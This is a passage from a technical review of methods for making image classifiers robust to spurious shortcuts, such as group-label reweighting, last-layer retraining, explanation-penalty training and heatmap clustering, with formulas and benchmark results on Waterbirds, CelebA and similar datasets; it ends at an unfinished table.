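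Most of the discrepancy comes from the baseline. The best run of ordinary training on CelebA used a learning rate of 0.0001 and an ℓ2 penalty of 0.1, a combination that Liu and colleagues had not tried. The trial may also have been a little unfair to JTT, which has six settings to tune, compared with four for ordinary training. JTT still clearly outperformed ordinary training on CivilComments, at 67.8% against 61.3%. But reweighting the classes did about as well as JTT there and better on average over the four datasets, in about half the time per epoch.

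### Refitting the last layer without group labels

Balancing the classes might also replace the group labels in last-layer retraining (DFR). In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the final layer on held-out data drawn equally from each class and used no group labels, even for tuning. On average, this achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% when they left the classes unbalanced.

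| Data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Selected by disagreement (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

(The CivilComments scores are higher than those given earlier because this version of the dataset has four broad groups instead of 16 narrower ones.)

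The 94% slightly overstates the method's performance. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because the validation set is evenly split. On MultiNLI, the classes were already equal, and class balancing did not help. CelebA is the best test of the four datasets because blond men are rare even among blond people, and the method scored 13 points below DFR on it.

SELF, in the third row, narrows that gap. LaBonte and colleagues compare the finished network with a copy saved early in training, select the held-out examples on which the two disagree most, and adjust the last layer on those. Only the selected examples need class labels, sometimes as few as 20, although tuning again uses some group labels. Selecting the network's errors instead worked about as well on three datasets but gave only 62.7% on CivilComments. On that dataset, the early copy does better on the worst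 group than the finished network, which contradicts JTT's assumption that networks learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, brings JTT's idea to the last layer. They train a network fully on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%. The network has not seen those images, so its errors on them are informative even if it has memorised the rest, and there is no need to stop the first run early. Let p be the probability that the network gives to an image's correct class. The image's weight in the refit is then proportional to

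exp(−γ × p) / (number of images in its class)

A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 50 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.99. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, not far from an even split.

AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. *Let Samples Speak*, a 2025 paper on finding biased samples by clustering, reports a mean over the four of 78.6% for AFR and 77.4% for JTT. AFR's advantage was larger in training time, where it added 6% to ordinary training and JTT added 205%. On Waterbirds, five group-labelled validation images were enough to tune AFR almost perfectly, whereas DFR trained on the same five did worse than ordinary training. With plenty of labels, DFR overtook AFR on CelebA.

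Qiu and colleagues traced AFR's weakness on CelebA to a limit that applies to any method of this kind. Blond women are the second-worst group and vastly outnumber blond men. Any weighting that emphasizes the men enough therefore emphasizes the women too, and accuracy on another group drops. The researchers also trained a neural network to find the weights that would best balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it failed. With true group-balanced weights, the same refit reached 86%. On this dataset, the first network's errors do not contain enough information to replace the group labels. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports the same order in reruns on CelebA, with 87.5% for DFR, 82.6% for SELF and 80.7% for AFR.

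### Inferring the groups

Other researchers try to infer the missing group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) trains a classifier, GIC, to detect a shortcut that hasn't been specified in advance. GIC's output has to predict the class in the training data, but its relationship to the class has to change in a second dataset with a different mix of groups. A core feature would meet the first condition but not the second. The second dataset can be unlabelled, although Han and Zou still use validation group labels to decide when to stop training.

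One experiment varied only the source of the inferred groups and kept the correction the same. Downsampling on CelebA scored 78.5% with groups taken from an ordinary network's errors and 86.1% with groups from GIC. On Waterbirds, the scores were 79.4% and 83.5%. Group DRO on Waterbirds still scored higher with true group labels (89.9%) than with groups from GIC (80.2%).

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* argues the opposite, that missing minority images is worse than flagging too many. Its method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain and still gained 23 points, perhaps because giving extra weight to an image the network already classifies correctly does little harm. That result comes from a single run on Waterbirds. Wrongly flagged images are probably harmless when they are scattered, but on CelebA they are concentrated among blond women, whose images outweigh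 those of blond men in training.

GIC's mistakes also raise doubt about whether the human labels match the shortcut the network uses. On CelebA, 91.7% of the mistakes were women placed in the men's group, typically women with short hair. When Han and Zou then trained on blends of images that share a class but differ in the shortcut, GIC's groups worked as well as true gender labels (89.4% and 89.3%). The network's shortcut may be closer to "looks like a typical man" than to the recorded gender. This evidence is only suggestive, since true labels did three points better in the same test on Waterbirds.

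Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the inferred groups into the network. After a first round of training, they split each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. They then train the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and can repeat the split. The final prediction is the class that contains the highest-scoring branch. The method uses no group labels for training or tuning, because the lowest accuracy among the inferred groups determines when to stop splitting.

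They also derive how many errors should come from minority groups. Suppose the shortcut matches the class in a share ρ of the data, and the first network follows the shortcut except in a share ε of cases. The minority share of its errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%. The corresponding figure for JTT's error set on Waterbirds was lower, about 46%, because the formula leaves out errors due to class imbalance. The hard branches caught 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, better than JTT's published scores on both and close to DFR's on CelebA. The approach fails if the minority's features are as easy to learn as the shortcut, because the minority images then never appear as errors.

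The highest recent scores again rely on group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data according to how much closer each image's features are to the average of its own class than to the other class's. It trains the network to work equally well on both halves, then refits the last layer on group-labelled validation data. The method averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In a controlled comparison, dividing the data with the network being trained, instead of a separate one, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before the refit. After the refit, both versions scored about 90%, within 0.3 points of each other.

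## The case for explanation feedback: telling the model what to ignore

Group labels correct a shortcut indirectly. A person who labels the backgrounds in Waterbirds already knows they are irrelevant, but the labels only change how much each image counts in training. Advocates of explanation feedback think people should be able to tell the model directly to ignore the background.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argue that a dataset often permits several classifiers that are equally accurate but follow different rules, so someone who knows the subject has to choose between them. They cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital and treated asthma as a sign of low risk, because the asthma patients in the records had received better care. A doctor who saw this in an explanation of the model would know the rule was dangerous.

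Group methods need examples in which the shortcut misleads, and Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that fields such as medical imaging may not have enough of them. A person can tell the model to ignore the background pixels even if the dataset contains no such examples, because the instruction applies equally to a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land.

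Researchers have found four main ways to turn such judgements into corrections, depending on whether the person judges pixels, saliency maps, concepts or edited images.

### Masks

Ross and colleagues start with images, class labels and masks, and produce a network that needs only the image when in use. Their explanation of a prediction is its input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. Let A(n,d) be 1 if a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let p(n,k) be the probability that the network gives to class k. The loss is then the sum of three terms:

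- the ordinary classification loss
- λ₁ × the sum over images and pixels of [A(n,d) × the gradient of Σₖ log p(n,k) with respect to pixel d]²
- λ₂ × the sum of the squared parameters

The second term is new. Suppose a simplified version penalises the gradient of a single score, 3 × (a pixel on the beak) + 5 × (a pixel on the lake). The gradients are 3 and 5. If the mask covers the lake, the penalty is 5²λ₁ = 25λ₁, and training can lower it only by shrinking the weight on the lake pixel. The classification loss then favours a larger weight on the beak pixel.

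The penalty applies only to irrelevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on relevant pixels should be. Ross and colleagues also chose to use a penalty rather than delete the masked pixels, because people draw masks imprecisely. An image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so a person can mask only some of the images.

One test of explanation feedback used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in a random corner of each image. The patch's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit in the training set and random in the test set. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When masks marked the patches as regions to ignore, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches. The shade matched the digit in every training image, so there was no minority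 group for group DRO or JTT to upweight.

Choosing λ₁ does not require group labels either. Validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation images contain the same shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. Missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

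If nobody can supply masks, the same loss can generate alternatives for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues train a network, mask the pixels with the largest gradients, and train a second network that has to rely on something else. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on digits without patches. Later researchers kept the general design but replaced the raw gradient with other saliency techniques. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares six methods of learning from feedback on explanations, including such versions of the penalty.

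### Yes-no judgements

Drawing a mask for every image is slow. Lee and colleagues add that binary masks fit poorly with saliency maps, whose values vary continuously, and that the mismatch can lower accuracy. Their method, CRAYON, needs only a yes or a no for each map:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and compute a saliency map for each training image. The technique, Grad-CAM, highlights the areas where the features that most affect the prediction respond.
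2. Show each image and its map to two people. For Waterbirds, the question was "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?"
3. Put the image in set R (relevant) if both say yes and in set I (irrelevant) if both say no. If they disagree, use the image only for the classification loss.
4. Train the network further with two extra losses, one for each set.

Let M be the original map and M′ the map of the network during further training, each divided by its own maximum so that its highest value is 1. The losses for a single image are:

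- relevant map: the sum over positions of M′ × (1 − M)
- irrelevant map: the sum over positions of M′ × M

The total loss is the classification loss plus α times the average relevant loss plus β times the average irrelevant loss. In effect, the network's own maps replace the hand-drawn mask, with good maps serving as patterns to keep and bad maps marking areas to avoid.

Suppose an image has two regions, and its map gives 0.2 to the bird and 1.0 to the background. Two people judge the map irrelevant. If the map does not change, the loss is 0.2 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.04. If the two values swap, the loss falls to 0.2 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.4. Making the whole map fainter would not reduce the loss, because dividing by the maximum would cancel the change.

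A "no" gives less information than a mask because it rules out the highlighted area but does not identify the right one. The network could lower the irrelevant loss by moving its highlight from one part of the forest to another. The images in R have to show the network where to look instead, which may be why Lee and colleagues set α 50 times as high as β on Waterbirds.

In another version of CRAYON, people give feedback on neurons. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, Lee and colleagues find the three image patches that activate it most strongly and ask people whether each patch shows the relevant thing, such as a bird's body. They remove the neurons for which most answers are no, then refit the final layer on the training data. On Waterbirds, they removed 1,034 neurons, about half the layer.

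The operation resembles last-layer retraining but uses human judgement instead of group-balanced data. It has the same difficulty with neurons that respond to both the core feature and the shortcut. Lee and colleagues also combine the two versions and report better results than 12 other methods on three datasets.

### Concept vectors

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hand X-rays that are brighter in one age group than in the others. A mask for brightness would have to cover the whole image, including the bones. In the paper's test with one type of network, the mask penalty left accuracy on brightened images at 49.8%, while a penalty on a concept vector raised it to 77.7%.

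Both of the methods described here take a trained network and a set of images with shortcut labels. The vector v comes from the activations a(x) at one layer and the shortcut labels t, which are 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not:

v = the sum over images of (a(x) − mean activation) × (t − mean label)

This vector points from the average activation of images without the shortcut to the average of images with it. An older method takes the vector from a linear classifier's weights, but noise can tilt that vector away from the line between the two averages. Dreyer and colleagues tested both kinds of vector by adding a shortcut to images and recording how the activations moved. For one of their networks, the overall alignment with that movement was above 90% for the vector between the averages and below 60% for vectors from classifiers.

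All the images should belong to one class, which, as Delzer and Bender explain, keeps the core feature roughly constant.

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) uses the vector to edit the activations. With v scaled to length 1 and z the mean activation of images without the shortcut, it replaces each activation a by

a′ = a + [v · (z − a)] v

The term in square brackets is the distance from a to z along v. If an image scores 5 along v and the average image without the shortcut scores 1, the edit subtracts 4 along v and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Every image then has the same score along v, so the later layers cannot use that score to tell classes apart. The result is the original network with one extra step between two layers, and in the simplest cases it needs no further training.

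P-ClArC makes this edit for every image and every class, which can do harm in two ways. If the directions for the shortcut and the core feature are not perpendicular, the edit also removes some of the core feature. A shortcut for one class may also be a valid feature for another. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. When they suppressed the timestamp for all classes, accuracy fell on classes such as "digital clock".

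Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) avoids the second problem by changing the loss instead of the activations. Let f(a) be the class scores that the later layers compute from a, and let m contain one number for each class. The loss is

classification loss + λ × (gradient of [m · f(a)] with respect to a, multiplied by v)²

The expression in the outer brackets is the network's sensitivity to the concept, so the penalty is zero when a small step along v leaves the weighted scores unchanged. Setting m to 1 for tench and 0 for every other class corrects only tench. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues set each entry of m at random to 1 or −1 for each image. Setting every entry to 1 worked less well, probably because a rise in one class's score could then cancel a fall in another's.

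The layers up to the one that supplies v must stay frozen during this training. Otherwise, the network could encode the shortcut in another direction, and v would no longer represent it. The penalty added about 20% to training time for one network, compared with 73% for a penalty on pixels.

Concept vectors are not fully distinct from group-label methods because they rely on the same shortcut labels, but they use them to define a direction to suppress instead of groups to balance. Delzer and Bender note that group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples from every group, while the vector needs only one class that contains images both with and without the shortcut.

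### Counterfactual images

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a person judges edited images, and these judgements produce new training data. Bender and colleagues start with a trained classifier, its training images with class labels, an image generator and a "teacher", who can be a human expert. They then repeat a cycle:

1. For each training image, choose another class and generate a counterfactual image that the classifier assigns to that class.
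2. Ask the teacher whether the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label. If it has, discard the edited image.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and measure its feedback accuracy.

Suppose a classifier of blond hair uses gender as a shortcut. To make it predict "not blond" for a blond woman, the generator may give her a man's face and leave her hair blond. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so CFKD adds the image to the training data as a blond man, the rarest group in CelebA. Counterfactuals that change the hair mostly fall into groups that are already large, so CFKD discards them.

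CFKD's counterfactual edits reveal the shortcut, so nobody has to name it in advance. CFKD can also create images for a group that has none. But each counterfactual tests the change from one class to one other class, so the number of images grows quickly with the number of classes.

Choosing the best round of retraining is difficult without group labels, since the validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy instead:

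feedback accuracy = counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class / all counterfactuals generated from the validation images

If edits to images of 100 blond and dark-haired people change the hair in 30 cases and something else in 70, the feedback accuracy is 30%. As the classifier comes to rely on hair, more of the edits have to change the hair, and the feedback accuracy approaches 100%.

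This measure is only as good as the teacher and the generator. Bender and colleagues use a generator called SCE, which changes the image in small steps to raise the score of the other class, while a diffusion model keeps the result realistic. SCE takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier because the original's gradients often produce meaningless noise. It also confines each edit to one feature and blocks that feature in later edits of the same image, so several counterfactuals can expose several shortcuts.

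An older generator, ACE, worked nearly as well as SCE when the shortcut was a small copyright tag, but did not help when the shortcut was the whole background. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a bias towards features that cover few pixels. A generator with this bias could also make feedback accuracy look too high, because it would seldom show the teacher the background shortcut.

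### When a model satisfies the penalty but keeps the shortcut

The main objection to explanation penalties is that a gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to an input. The patches in Decoy MNIST come in ten shades during training, from 255 down to 30 in steps of 25. A network's output could depend on the shade in steps, staying flat around each of the ten values and jumping halfway between them. The gradient on the patch would then be zero in every training image, so the penalty would be zero, but the network would still use the patch to predict the digit.

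Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a flexible family of functions with adjustable smoothness. Their example has two input features, one of which is a shortcut, and the fitted function must have zero slope along the shortcut at every training point. They show that changing the shortcut by δ can still change the output by an amount at least proportional to δ. The only way to make this amount small is to make the whole family of functions very smooth.

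Heo and colleagues observed the same behaviour in a small neural network trained on points in a plane. The network was supposed to ignore the vertical coordinate, so the boundary between the classes should have been vertical. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary was vertical near the training points but curved elsewhere. It became straight only when they added strong weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty), which makes a network smoother.

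Smoothing also makes the network less sensitive to the core feature, because weight decay does not target only the shortcut. Heo and colleagues measured this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the image. The gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to both the decoy and the digit. The typical gradient on the decoy fell to 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit.

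Their alternative is to change the masked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

loss = classification loss on the image + α × the highest classification loss for any change of up to κ in each masked pixel

This method tests a range of values for the masked pixels, not just the slope at one point. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so Heo and colleagues approximate it by averaging over random noise, by searching with gradient steps, or by computing an upper limit on the loss. The method works less well when there are many irrelevant features. In a linear example with random noise, D irrelevant features each predict the answer exactly, and one relevant feature predicts it with a noise variance of 1/K. The relevant feature then gets a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, the weight is 50% with 10 irrelevant features but only 1% with 1,000.

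Combining the two penalties worked best overall. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the harder Decoy MNIST and two real datasets. In the plant dataset, the task is to recognise diseased leaves, and the shortcut is the nutrient solution behind them. ISIC is the set of skin photographs with coloured patches.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
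| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes (gradient search) | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Gradient penalty and worst-case changes | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The low scores for group DRO are weak evidence of how well group labels work. On Decoy MNIST and the plant dataset, the groups in this comparison are the classes, so they contain no information about the shortcut. The ISIC groups do contain this information, but no malignant lesion has a patch, so the group that would contradict the shortcut is empty. Heo and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair to group DRO, because the other methods receive a mask for each image.

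On ISIC, some of the gradient penalty's improvement in worst-group accuracy may come from predicting "benign" more often. The penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method was more balanced, with 69.6% on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on malignant lesions.

Even if the penalty worked everywhere, a model could still use the wrong property of the right object. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) reports this problem on CLEVR-Hans, a set of artificial scenes in which properties such as an object's colour serve as shortcuts. After feedback on saliency maps, the maps highlighted the relevant objects, but accuracy was 99.7% on validation images, which contained the shortcut, and 70.8% on test images, which did not. Correcting a model that bases its predictions on named properties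 instead of pixels raised test accuracy to 91.3%.

Feedback also tends to improve the explanation people see more than other explanations of the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) compares several methods that correct a model through its explanations. Judged by accuracy, all of them overcame the shortcut, but they improved maps from the saliency technique used in training more than maps from other techniques. A clean map from the training technique is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer uses the shortcut.

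Penalties on concepts have a similar problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) penalises a network's reliance on a concept during training, and corrects reliance on the background in Waterbirds even when the background matches the label in every training image. But the penalty sometimes failed because the concept moved to a new direction, disappeared from the activations, or took a nonlinear form that no single direction can represent. Freezing the earlier layers, as RR-ClArC does, prevents such changes in the activations used to compute the concept vector, but doesn't help if the vector was inaccurate to begin with.

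### Robust explanations

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, respond to the objection by strengthening the gradient penalty. (Wicker and Piratla had also worked on the perturbation study.) Their method, "robustly right for the right reasons" or R4, penalises the largest gradient on the masked pixels anywhere near the training image:

loss = classification loss + λ × the largest gradient on the masked pixels after any change to those pixels of size up to ε

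The imaginary network with a stepped response would no longer avoid the penalty, provided that ε is large enough to reach the jumps. This is because a change of size ε to the masked pixels can alter the output by at most δ × ε if the slope along them never exceeds δ within this neighbourhood. A small slope at the training image alone does not guarantee this limit.

Finding the largest gradient is again too hard to do exactly, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the one that gives the largest gradient. Adv-R4 searches for that change with gradient steps. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 computes an upper bound on the gradient by tracking the range of possible values through every layer of the network, but in large networks this bound may be far too high to be useful.

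The next table gives worst-group accuracies. Its version of Decoy MNIST uses the small corner patch, which explains why the gradient penalty does much better here than in the previous table. Decoy DERM adds similar coloured patches to photographs of skin.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
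| Gradient penalty and worst-case changes | 88.1% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

Cert-R4 has a clear lead on the two artificial datasets. The results on real images are less certain, because the standard deviation between runs was 9.2 points for Cert-R4 on ISIC and 29 points for Rand-R4 on the plant dataset. Cert-R4 also lost accuracy quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the size of the network, and they did not apply it to their largest image network, a ResNet-18. None of the experiments on R4 or its predecessors used Waterbirds, so these scores cannot be compared with the roughly 90% that group methods reach on that dataset.

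Ghitu and colleagues then removed masks from Decoy MNIST while keeping all the images. The gradient penalty and the perturbation method deteriorated quickly. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 did much better, and Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left. When they removed images and masks together, Cert-R4 lost less than 10% on either artificial dataset. They conclude that masks on 20% of the training images can be enough.

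The comparison with older methods is weaker than it looks, because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. They had first held weight decay constant and found, surprisingly, that the older methods' worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST hardly changed as masks were removed. It fell quickly when they altered the weight decay. Much of the older methods' success on this dataset may therefore have come from the smoothing effect of weight decay rather than from the masks, and their decline in the main test may partly reflect weaker smoothing. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, so its result does not have this problem.

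Masks did help in the original method. Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without masks, and adding the masks raised performance from 55% to about 96%. Weight decay also does not correct shortcuts in general, since strong weight decay made ordinary training much worse on the minority groups in Waterbirds.

R4 was more sensitive to errors in the masks than to the number of masks. Ghitu and colleagues enlarged, shrank, shifted and misplaced the masks on both artificial datasets. Enlarged masks lowered accuracy the most, because they also penalised the core feature. Shifted and misplaced masks lowered it too, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Shrunken masks had little effect. An annotator who is unsure where the bird ends and the background begins should therefore leave the doubtful pixels out of the mask.

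## The mixed approach: using explanations to find the groups

Some researchers use explanations only to find the shortcut and the images that contain it. They then pass these groups to a method such as group DRO or last-layer retraining (DFR). Group methods correct shortcuts well but need someone to supply the groups, while a network can satisfy an explanation penalty and still keep the shortcut. Combining the two could avoid both problems. The explanations can also be rough, because they only have to sort images. A heatmap too blurred to make a good mask may still show whether the network relied on the bird or the forest.

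### A phrase from a user

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, describe a system of that name in which users write a few words about what a classifier gets wrong. It relies on CLIP, a pretrained model that turns both images and text into vectors, so that an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. The procedure is:

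1. Train a linear classifier in the ordinary way on top of CLIP's frozen image network.
2. Show the user validation images from one class, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the misclassified ones on the right.
3. Ask the user what the misclassified images tend to have in them.
4. Compute the similarity between the user's phrase and each image, and split the class in two at a threshold.
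5. Show the user the split and an error score, and let them try other phrases.
6. Split the training images of that class in the same way, and retrain the classifier to minimise the larger of the two subsets' average losses.

The error score is 2 × (A − 0.5), where A is the best accuracy any threshold achieves in separating errors from correct predictions, counting both kinds equally. Suppose "forest" matches 80% of the misclassified waterbirds and 30% of the correctly classified ones. Then A is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, and the score is 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for an uninformative phrase to 1 for a perfect one.

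Users supply the explanation themselves by guessing what the errors have in common. They see no heatmap or other account of the model's reasoning. Step 6 then works like group DRO, using the phrase in place of shortcut labels.

Lee, Lam and colleagues tested Clarify on 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but needed no knowledge of machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracies for classifiers built on the same CLIP network.

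| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| DFR with true group labels | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 81.3% | 89.2% |

The reported average gain in worst-group accuracy is 17.1%, but it depends heavily on the dataset and the baseline. Compared with ordinary training, feedback from the average participant raised this accuracy by 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA. Balancing the classes, which needs no feedback, would have achieved about two thirds of the CelebA gain.

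These averages are also optimistic, because they count only the phrase that gave each participant the highest worst-group accuracy. Someone without group labels could not identify that phrase and would have to choose one by its error score. On CelebA, choosing this way most often led to "men", which names the shortcut. But the phrases that worked best on Waterbirds included "beak" and "red" as well as "forest" and "water". A phrase can evidently help without describing the background if CLIP's similarity scores happen to split the images usefully.

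With a larger CLIP network, the researchers' own phrases worked about as well as true group labels on CelebA, giving a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 88.1% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, the phrases raised worst-group accuracy only from 79.5% to 81.8%, while group DRO reached 88.5%.

Clarify is most useful where nobody has group labels. Lee, Lam and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and wrote the phrases themselves. They used automatic captions and keywords to narrow the search to 100 classes and found 31 subpopulations on which the model did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on these subpopulations from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

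The model therefore still failed on most of these images. Some of the gain may be regression to the mean, since the researchers chose the subpopulations because the original model made errors on them in the validation images. The weaknesses seem to be real, because they reappeared in ImageNet-V2, a test set with a different distribution. But not all of them are shortcuts. "Snow weasel", "black minivan" and "tea cup" describe varieties of the object, and a model could misclassify these because its training data contained few examples of them.

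Human input mattered on ImageNet. An automated system, Bias-to-Text, extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images and ranks them by how well they separate errors from correct predictions. Its top keyword was often close to the class itself, such as "goat" for the bighorn sheep. Retraining on the groups these keywords defined slightly lowered the model's score on them, from 45.2% to 44.3%. The phrase the researchers chose was never the top keyword and was among the top ten for only 5 of the 31 classes. However, Clarify works only if the user can describe the problem in a few words and CLIP can interpret them, which is doubtful for medical scans.

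### Clusters of heatmaps

ExMap, the system by Chakraborty and colleagues, finds the groups without human input. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every validation image, then clusters the heatmaps from all classes together. Each combination of class and cluster serves as a group for DFR. If the heatmaps in one cluster highlight the background and those in another highlight the bird, balancing the groups makes the background less useful for prediction.

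The table compares ExMap with GEORGE, an older method that clusters the network's activations and uses no explanations. Both pass their groups to DFR, and the figures are worst-group accuracies. The digits are coloured red or blue, and in 99% of cases the colour indicates whether the digit is above four. UrbanCars has composite images of city and country cars, with the background or a nearby object as the shortcut.

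| Dataset | Ordinary training | Activation clusters (GEORGE) | Heatmap clusters (ExMap) | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Heatmap clusters recover most of the benefit of true group labels, but activation clusters do nearly as well, trailing by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The Waterbirds result is even weaker evidence for heatmaps, because LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% on that dataset by balancing only the classes.

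Heatmaps helped much more when UrbanCars contained both shortcuts. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when the background and the object were both unusual for the car. It fell by 69.0 points after ordinary training, 63.4 with activation clusters and 30.7 with heatmap clusters (ExMap). With DFR, which uses true labels, the drop was 14.2 points with labels for both shortcuts, 19.1 with labels for the object alone and 33.2 with labels for the background alone. ExMap, without shortcut labels, did slightly better than DFR with background labels alone but worse than DFR with object labels alone. Using only background labels also made the model more dependent on the object. When only the object was unusual, that model's accuracy fell by 29.2 points, compared with 14.2 after ordinary training.

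In another test, on Waterbirds images with the background removed, average accuracy was 44.2% for ordinary training, 64.7% for DFR with true labels and 78.5% for ExMap. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that ExMap's model relies least on the background. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 93.7% even in its worst group when the birds stood on plain grey. The result may depend on what replaces the background, or on other differences between the networks.

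ExMap's clustering follows an older technique, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which includes a person. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the procedure is:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image. It can show relevance in a deeper layer of the network instead of in the pixels.
2. Give each pair of heatmaps, hᵢ and hⱼ, the similarity sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ is a tuned width. Set it to zero if they are not near neighbours.
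3. Put the similarities in a matrix S, and let D be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Find the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Use each image's entries in these eigenvectors as its coordinates, which place strongly linked heatmaps close together.
5. Look for clusters among the points, decide which ones reflect a shortcut, and give all the images in a cluster the same shortcut label.

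SpRAy saves work in step 5 because a person judges a few clusters instead of thousands of images. Working in a deeper layer can also separate features that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour, which a pixel heatmap would show in the same place.

### How accurate are the inferred labels?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets, most with only ten images in each minority group. In the simplest, Squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the other datasets, the shortcuts were the opacity of a watermark for smiling faces, the colour cast of two hospitals' images for breast-cancer tissue, and size for ovarian follicles. For each group, the table shows what share of the images SpRAy assigned to it had the correct shortcut label.

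| Dataset | Minority groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
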